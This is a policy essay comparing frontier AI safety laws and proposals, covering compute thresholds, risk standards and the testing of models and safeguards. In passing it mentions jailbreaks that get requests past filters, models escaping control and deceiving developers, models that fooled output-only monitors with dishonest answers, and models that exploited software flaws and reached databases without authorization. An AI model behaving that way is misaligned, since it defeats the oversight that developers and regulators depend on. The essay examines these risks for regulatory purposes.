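# Mitigation requirements for frontier AI beyond transparency

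## What transparency laws require and what they leave to developers

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies train them, because training takes enormous computing power. The abilities that help programmers and biologists could also help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. A capable enough model might also act in ways that its developer didn't intend and can't stop. California, New York and Illinois enacted laws aimed at these dangers between September 2025 and July 2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already covered these models.

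The three states mostly enacted transparency requirements, which oblige developers to publish or report information but not to reach a set level of safety. A mitigation requirement obliges the developer to reduce the risk, or lets a public authority make it do so. Much of the argument over frontier AI law is about whether, and how soon, legislators should add mitigation requirements.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion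 in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

All these laws center on the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it tests for, makes decisions about and reduces catastrophic risks. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, describes the tests that show whether a model has crossed it, and lists the safeguards the developer will then apply, such as filters, monitoring or limits on who may use the model. Companies wrote these documents before any law required them. Twenty companies signed a promise to write them at the Seoul AI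 summit in May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### What the three states require

Since January 1, 2026, a large frontier developer in California has had to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Four of the ten topics it must cover are the core of risk management: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow when a model crosses one, the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and the use of outside assessors. The other six are the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model), incident response, internal governance, the risks of the company's own use of its models, the standards the company draws on, and how it revises the framework.

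SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law does not set thresholds, prescribe tests or require minimum safeguards. A company can apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it uses none. CSIS also treats outside evaluation under SB 53 as optional, with companies required only to disclose whether it took place.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions), and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents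 within 15 days. A company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes if it describes the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith does not violate this rule.

The main change from the voluntary period is that a company must now follow its own published framework or face a civil penalty.

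New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 almost clause by clause, with some minor differences. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. It may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. It also needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California the company picks the schedule and informs the state. The demand for detail gives New York's officials a stronger basis for rejecting a vague document, but a detailed description of a poor safeguard would still satisfy it.

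Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws. According to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must have a framework, updated yearly, that covers risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, governance, third-party evaluations and internal use. They must also publish a transparency report before releasing each new or substantially modified model. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework requirement does not apply until January 1, 2028. The annual independent audits, which distinguish Illinois from the other two states, also begin then. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws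 together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere.

### How a developer can comply with weak safeguards

An imaginary company has $2 billion in revenue and a new model above the computing threshold. In its published framework, the company classes a model as dangerous once it can guide someone with a biology degree through producing a lethal pathogen. When that happens, the company will "apply appropriate content filtering", and a committee of three executives will review the results before release.

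Suppose a company's tests show that its model has crossed a risk threshold. The company installs a filter that blocks any question containing a word from a list. Its own testers get past the filter within an afternoon by rephrasing their questions. The company's committee reads the results, notes that a competitor will release a similar model next month, and approves the launch. The transparency report accurately states that the model crossed the threshold, the company applied a filter, testers got past it, and no outside evaluator took part.

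The company does not appear to have breached SB 53. Its framework covers the required topics, and the company did what the framework promised and reported honestly. Under the RAISE Act, it would have to explain the filter more fully. An attorney general might point to the definition of a framework, which refers to protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and argue that such a weak filter does not mitigate them. But that argument seems unlikely to succeed because the statute does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Other law, including negligence law, still applies, though a negligence claim usually can't be brought until someone has been harmed.

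The same launch would be a violation if the framework also said, "We will not release a model if our testers can get past its filter." A company that breaks a firm promise can face a penalty, while a rival that releases an equally dangerous model under vaguer wording pays nothing. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague language and is probably the weakest point in the design. The company could also have changed the sentence before the launch. SB 53 lets developers make material changes to a framework at any time, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it sets no standard for the justification.

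In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature says it intends to create more transparency and acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law contains no general duty to take that care.

### The stronger duties that legislators removed

A year earlier, at the end of August 2024, both houses of the California Legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It applied to models above the same computing threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train, and to expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It mainly required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes by a model acting with limited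 human oversight.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and build the capability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy under its control. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have prohibited release and most internal use.

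From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior officer would also have signed an annual statement to the attorney general, including an assessment of the risk that following the company's own protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. The imaginary company would have had to disclose the weakness of its filter in this statement, which has no counterpart in SB 53.

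The bill also directed courts judging reasonable care to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could have followed its protocol fully and still lost if a judge found the protocol inadequate.

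Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. The objection about size fits poorly with his signing of SB 53 a year later, since that law keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue floor for its main duties. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's duty of care, ban on unreasonable risk, shutdown capability and audits, so these seem to have been the larger obstacle.

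After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of that report. SB 53 was less demanding than the vetoed bill, and legislators weakened it further before the final vote. The successive drafts on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that they removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030 and a requirement that developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

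New York went through the same process in about a year. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, introduced in March 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required annual independent audits and protections for employees who raise concerns. The version both houses passed in June, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped the audits and employee protections but kept the ban, along with a duty to implement "appropriate safeguards". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but only after negotiating a replacement with lawmakers, which she signed in March 2026. The replacement repealed the earlier article and dropped both the ban and the safeguards duty. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute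 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the new text largely reproduces California's law while keeping several New York provisions.

CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals have generally failed, while those close to existing industry practice have become law. The enacted laws resemble the transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025, under which companies would publish a safety framework, release a summary of tests with each new model, and certify that they had kept to their own commitments. Europe is a partial exception. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate risks, although its negotiators considered nothing that went as far as SB 1047. The Act states this duty broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

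### Whether disclosure is enough

The argument for requiring only disclosure begins with how little anyone knows about which safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules risk entrenching ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed. Once a law prescribes a particular test, companies build teams around it and vendors sell it, and it is likely to stay in the statute after better tests exist. Developers also have much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, so that legislators can use that evidence later.

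The quality of that evidence is uncertain. Developers choose their own tests, so two companies' results may not be comparable. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual report on incidents, first due in 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. Officials may learn a good deal from the incident reports and summaries, but outside researchers will depend mostly on what the companies decide to publish.

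The argument is strong against a statute that names a technique, but weaker against SB 1047. That bill's duty of care named no technique, and "reasonable care" would have shifted as industry practice improved. The fair complaint against such a standard is uncertainty rather than entrenchment, since a developer cannot know in advance what a court will call reasonable. The need for evidence also does not justify disclosure alone for very long. The Carnegie report itself says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and it notes that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. It recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation, get fuller information on serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of its authors has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services,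 which receives the SB 53 filings, and another to Anthropic.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) argues that structural constraints weaken the traditional tools for regulating the development of ever more capable AI systems at the global frontier, though he thinks governments can regulate the use of AI systems inside their countries. If he is right, that is a problem for SB 1047, whose duties began before training. It seems less of a problem for the original RAISE bill, whose ban applied to deployment.

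The argument for requiring more than transparency starts with the imaginary company above, which acted lawfully because it had set its own standard. Competition makes developers more likely to set low standards. A developer that spends a month improving a filter loses customers and revenue straight away, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Publicity could correct this if buyers, investors or employees abandoned developers with weak frameworks.

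Some evidence suggests that developers fell short when publicity was the main pressure on them. The 2025 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A separate tracker of the Seoul promises gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Such scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a low grade can reflect poor reporting, poor safety or both. They also assess voluntary commitments, whereas SB 53 has since made a large developer's published framework binding.

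Under SB 53, a developer can still change the content of its framework. Companies could rewrite their policies whenever they liked under the voluntary system, and the case for mitigation requirements rests partly on the fear that competition will lead them to weaken those policies. SB 53 adds a requirement to publish changes and explain them in writing. But if a developer's framework is weaker in 2027 than it was in 2026, California has no power under SB 53 to require the developer to restore the old version. A legal minimum would limit how far a developer could weaken its framework, which even full disclosure cannot do.

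Several federal proposals from 2026 would go beyond disclosure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed private bodies would assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks are adequate, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave to the developers. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do the independent checking itself at first, because a private market for it does not yet exist.

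OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), citing the risks of cyber offense and biological misuse and early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Khan's provision-by-provision reading of the proposal, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI published it the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI.

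### Status of the main laws and proposals

| Law or proposal | Author | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | June 2024 | Law; Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 |
| SB 53 | California Legislature | Signed September 29, 2025 | Law; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York State Legislature | Signed December 19, 2025; replacement text signed March 27, 2026 | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
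| SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | Signed July 6, 2026 | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Bill, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Introduced September 2026 | Bill, not law |
| Frontier Model Transparency Framework | Anthropic | 2025 | Company proposal |
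| Democratic Governance of Frontier AI | OpenAI | June 2, 2026 | Company proposal |
| The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Undated | Advocacy group's proposal |

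## Which developers are covered and how much risk is too much

A law that requires a minimum level of safety must specify which developers it covers and how much risk is too much. Legislators have mostly used numerical thresholds to define coverage, such as a number of computing operations or dollars of revenue, and general terms like "reasonable" or "acceptable" to limit risk.

### Training compute

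No one can tell how dangerous a model is before testing it, so a law needs an easier way to identify which models deserve attention. Most laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and for years it correlated fairly well with capability.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which triggers the Act's strictest duties. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September. The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June uses the EU's threshold but would exempt smaller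 companies.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and that training a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, which is above all these thresholds. In two years, a competitor could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold, and in five years with about 6 × 10^24, below the European one as well.

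Training compute also doesn't include the computing a model uses while it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024, which worked through a problem before replying and did better the longer it ran. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Dozens of small models working together raise the same problem.

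How to count training compute can also be disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count part of a training run twice if a crash forced it to repeat that part. If a model keeps learning after release, all its use might count as training. A company near the threshold would have reason to pick a method that kept it below, and two states with identical thresholds could disagree about whether the same model exceeds them.

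Falling hardware prices cause the opposite error. As computing gets cheaper, more companies pass 10^26 operations with models that are no longer near the frontier, and officials spend their time on the wrong developers. So whoever maintains the threshold may need to raise or lower it.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official could therefore correct a threshold that had become too easy to cross, but could not extend coverage to a developer that used only 5 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous its model, unless Congress passed another law. This restriction fits badly with the bill's own criteria, which require the official to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic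 risk, allowing for advances in efficiency. The official could easily conclude from these criteria that a threshold should fall but have no power to lower it.

Europe's arrangement seems better than letting Congress alone decide when the law reaches new companies, which the sponsors may have wanted. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and it can also designate a single model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. This lets it cover one dangerous model without covering every other model of the same size. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and a startup planning a training run does have a fair interest in knowing that an agency won't suddenly bring it under the law.

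### Revenue, spending and rules aimed at companies

Most American laws and proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. Under the FRONTIER Act, every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each release and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed body to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

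Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended the tiers by saying that not every AI developer needs the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But outsiders routinely judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough only in the top tier. A developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years could release a model as dangerous as a top-tier company's without that review.

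The bill also applies the heavier duties only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on AI over three years and sold nothing would not count as large under the FRONTIER Act, or under SB 53, which looks at revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory if it exceeded the compute threshold, because the proposal requires either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. Such a laboratory is plausible, since investors have put large sums into AI companies that had no product. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but it has little to do with whether its models are dangerous.

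Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier developers to banks. Regulators supervise banks continuously because a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

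The comparison is somewhat persuasive because several of the dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a new training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its monitoring. It might also have a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and run them together. If a rule only required each model to be assessed separately, the assessments could miss the danger of the combination.

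However, a spending threshold has the same efficiency problem. If dangerous models become cheap to train, their developers can stay under $1 billion as easily as under 10^26 operations, and a company that modifies someone else's downloadable model may spend very little. Rules aimed at companies work best while the danger is limited to a few rich developers, so they seem a good choice for the next few years but not enough on their own after that.

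### Capability thresholds

A more direct rule would cover any model that can do something dangerous, whatever it cost. Anthropic thinks such a capability threshold may make sense over time. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a detailed blueprint for federal regulation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would start with developers that have trained a model using 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would adjust the compute figure as it became less informative, and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

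Under a capability trigger, someone has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to investigate, since a company that never finds a dangerous ability stays outside the law. Researchers also disagree about which behaviors should count as dangerous, especially when the concern is that a model deceives its developer.

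Legislators can avoid most of this by using a compute or spending threshold to determine who must test, and the test results to determine which safeguards the developer needs. Safety frameworks already tie safeguards to test results, so the law would only have to require the testing.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. During that time, the model could escape control or help build a more dangerous successor. ARI says there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds before release. Its blueprint therefore defines "deployment" to include internal use, so all its safety standards and outside examinations also apply to unreleased models.

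The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but some of its requirements also cover internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and the developer must send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months. For very large developers, the adequacy assessment also covers internal use. But the public report on each model is due only at release. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report every six months, covering internal models only where they are substantially riskier than the models outsiders can use.

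The EU AI Act may not cover a model that a company keeps only for its own research, however capable it is. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a developer places on the EU market, and its recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company size | Internal use |
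|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No test | Uncertain for models kept off the EU market |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the main duties | Framework and confidential summaries |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Framework and confidential summaries |
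| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | As above, plus adequacy assessment |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion research spending a year | Risk reports, for substantially riskier models |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million training spending in the past year | All standards and examinations |
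| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample text | No test | Over $1 billion AI research spending in a calendar year | Depends on the duties attached |

### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, a test of their conduct. The original RAISE bill would instead have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk, which depends on how much danger remains after the developer's precautions.

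A court decides whether a developer took reasonable care by comparing its conduct with that of a careful developer in the same position. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge: a defendant should have taken a precaution if it cost less than the probability of the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a better filter costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It prevents $50 million in expected harm a year, so a careful developer would install it.

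Following industry practice is not always a defense to negligence. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. This matters for frontier AI because the handful of companies developing it could all settle on weak safeguards.

A developer might take every known precaution and still have a very dangerous model, because nobody knows how to make it safe. A reasonable care standard could permit the model's release, unless a court counted withholding it as a precaution. A ban on unreasonable risk would more clearly prohibit the release.

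But "unreasonable" leaves open whether benefits can justify a risk. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 used the same term, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of a ban on asbestos, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not justified the ban's costs. In 2016, Congress amended the law to require the agency to ignore costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. Anyone who uses the term for AI should say whether risks can be weighed against costs and benefits.

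One of Anthropic's proposed enforcement options would instead let an agency seek fines or restrictions if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. The proposal does not define "significant", which one evaluator might take to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000. It also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, in which case the developer or the independent evaluator would in effect decide what the word meant.

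### Lines drawn by developers or by a regulator

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable but requires them to set their criteria in advance. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define tiers, mostly by what a model can do, explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards or not proceed. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement to stop. The Commission can also enforce the Act's general duty to mitigate, so a company with very lax criteria should not be able to defend itself merely by showing that it met them.

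Still, companies have an interest in criteria they can meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. The group is campaigning for such a standard, and a company can have good reasons to revise a commitment. But a system in which developers set their own criteria has no check on whether those reasons are good.

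ARI would give the decision to a federal regulator. Every framework would have to cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each, the developer would explain its tests and why they suffice, set thresholds at which it must act, and state when it will notify the government. The regulator would hold the framework to minimum standards, which it would update on a fixed cycle using industry practice, government analysis and outside research. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require all developers to match it. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should stop further development or deployment until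 they settled it.

The regulator could relax a technical requirement in these standards as safety science improved, but could never reduce the public's margin of safety. The FRONTIER Act's rule on coverage works in the opposite direction, permitting only changes that remove developers from the law. A one-way rule has drawbacks here too. A regulator who can't undo a mistake may start with lenient standards, and comparing safety margins from one cycle to the next requires a measurement that nobody yet has. ARI also does not specify how much risk the first set of standards should allow.

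### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the other American proposals to defining how much risk is too much. Assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Every assessor would have to apply this standard. The bill would penalize very large developers for refusing an assessment, denying access or misreporting, but not simply for falling short of the standard.

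Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to society and has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, or $100 million a year. The benefits are 100 times larger, so the model passes the cost-benefit test, and it would keep passing until the yearly chance of disaster rose to 1 in 100. If the law instead set a fixed ceiling of 1 in a million on that chance, the same model would exceed it by a factor of 100.

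A reasonable argument for the cost-benefit test is that a fixed ceiling leaves out what people lose when a model stays off the market. A model that sped up vaccine development might prevent far more deaths than it risked. The test can also be stricter than the ceiling when the harm is large enough. Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people and the assessor valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. A $10 billion benefit would then justify a yearly chance of disaster of only about 1 in 8 million.

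The bigger weakness is that the test compares totals. The hypothetical model already passes, so its developer does not have to buy the $5 million filter that would halve the risk, although a court applying Hand's formula would expect it to. For a very profitable model, the FRONTIER Act's standard may therefore be weaker than ordinary negligence law. The definition also does not say whose benefits count. If a rival sells a nearly identical model, the public gains much less from this one than its revenue suggests, and the people who would be harmed by a catastrophe may get little of the benefit. Regulations could address some of these problems, but the bill's definition does not require them to.

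### Numerical limits in other industries

Nuclear regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk for decades. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of prompt death from other accidents. The Commission's staff also use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, which need not harm anyone outside the plant. Britain's nuclear regulator sets a target more like the ones AI laws would need. The chance that accidents at a site kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million. British operators must also keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth.

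American and European aviation guidance limits the probability of any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash to about 1 in a billion per flight hour. To set this limit, regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, and divided the result among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

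The British approach looks like the best one for AI, because it combines a ceiling on risk with a duty to take worthwhile precautions below it. The hypothetical model would exceed the ceiling tenfold, no matter how profitable it was. A developer that brought its risk below the ceiling would still have to add cheap, effective filters.

Applying any such number to AI is much harder. Aviation engineers know from many millions of flight hours how often parts fail, and can combine those rates to estimate the chance that several fail together. Even this method is unreliable when failures share a cause, as at Fukushima in 2011, when one tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators. AI has no comparable failure record, because no frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe of the size these laws address.

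Many of the dangers also involve a person looking for weak points. If a filter blocks 99.9% of harmful questions, an attacker can rephrase a question until it gets through and then tell others how, so the chance of failure is higher than 1 in 1,000. The risk also keeps changing after the assessment, as users connect the model to new tools or give it more computing time per question. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends more on the systems around a model than on the model itself.

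Suppose a careful team estimates the invented model's yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 but admits that it could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The expected harm would equal the benefits if the true risk were 1 in 100, and the model would meet the fixed ceiling if it were 1 in a million. The range of error is as wide as the gap between the two tests, so a developer with a launch date would have an incentive to argue for the lowest estimate.

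For now, regulators will probably have to base standards on things they can observe, such as what a model can do and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards. ARI does this by basing its standards on capabilities and conduct. A legislature could still set a numerical risk limit to guide how strict those standards should be, but no court could currently verify that a developer had met a limit of 1 in a million.

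## Testing models and their safeguards

If a regulator bases its standards on what a model can do and how hard its safeguards are to defeat, someone has to measure both. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model's safeguards would stop people from getting that help. The leading developers already run both kinds of evaluation before major releases, but they mostly decide for themselves how to run them.

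### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation starts with an account of how harm could occur. For a biological weapon, testers might picture someone with a biology degree and no experience with pathogens, list the steps that person would need to take to cause an outbreak, and work out where such people usually fail. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. Without this account, nobody can tell what a high score on a biology exam means for public safety.

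The testers then measure capability. The cheapest method is a set of questions with known answers. For a more realistic test, they give the model a computer and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated network. The most direct method is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

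Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan. The research group Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with access to mid-2025 models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may not hold today, but it is a reason not to rely on written tests alone.

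Testers also have to work hard to bring out a model's abilities. A released model refuses many dangerous questions, so testing it may measure its refusals instead of its knowledge. For a good capability test, testers use a version that doesn't refuse, give it tools and plenty of computing time, and sometimes train it further on the task. Someone who stole the weights could do all of this too. If testers try less hard than an attacker would, they will underestimate the danger.

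For the safeguard test, testers attack the model in the form users will get. They look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a request past the safeguards, and especially for "universal" jailbreaks that work on almost any question in a dangerous field. They should record how long they spent, what access they had and whether the answers they extracted were correct. Without the check for correctness, an automated grader can count a dishonest answer as a successful attack even though the attacker got nothing useful. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models gave such answers to harmful requests and fooled every monitor that looked only at the output.

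The next step is to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to use a model in an attack, 1 in 20 would get past the safeguards, and the model would raise the chance of success by 1 in 1,000 for each person who did. The model would then add 200 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If half of the 200 people could get past the safeguards, it would add one a decade. Safeguard tests help estimate how many people would get past the safeguards, and capability tests help estimate how much the model would help them. A company mostly has to guess how many people would try, although intelligence agencies may know more.

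Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, limit who can use it or withhold it. Internal use needs a separate, earlier decision. Tests of the public filters do little to inform that decision, because employees may use versions of the model without those filters.

### What each law or proposal would require

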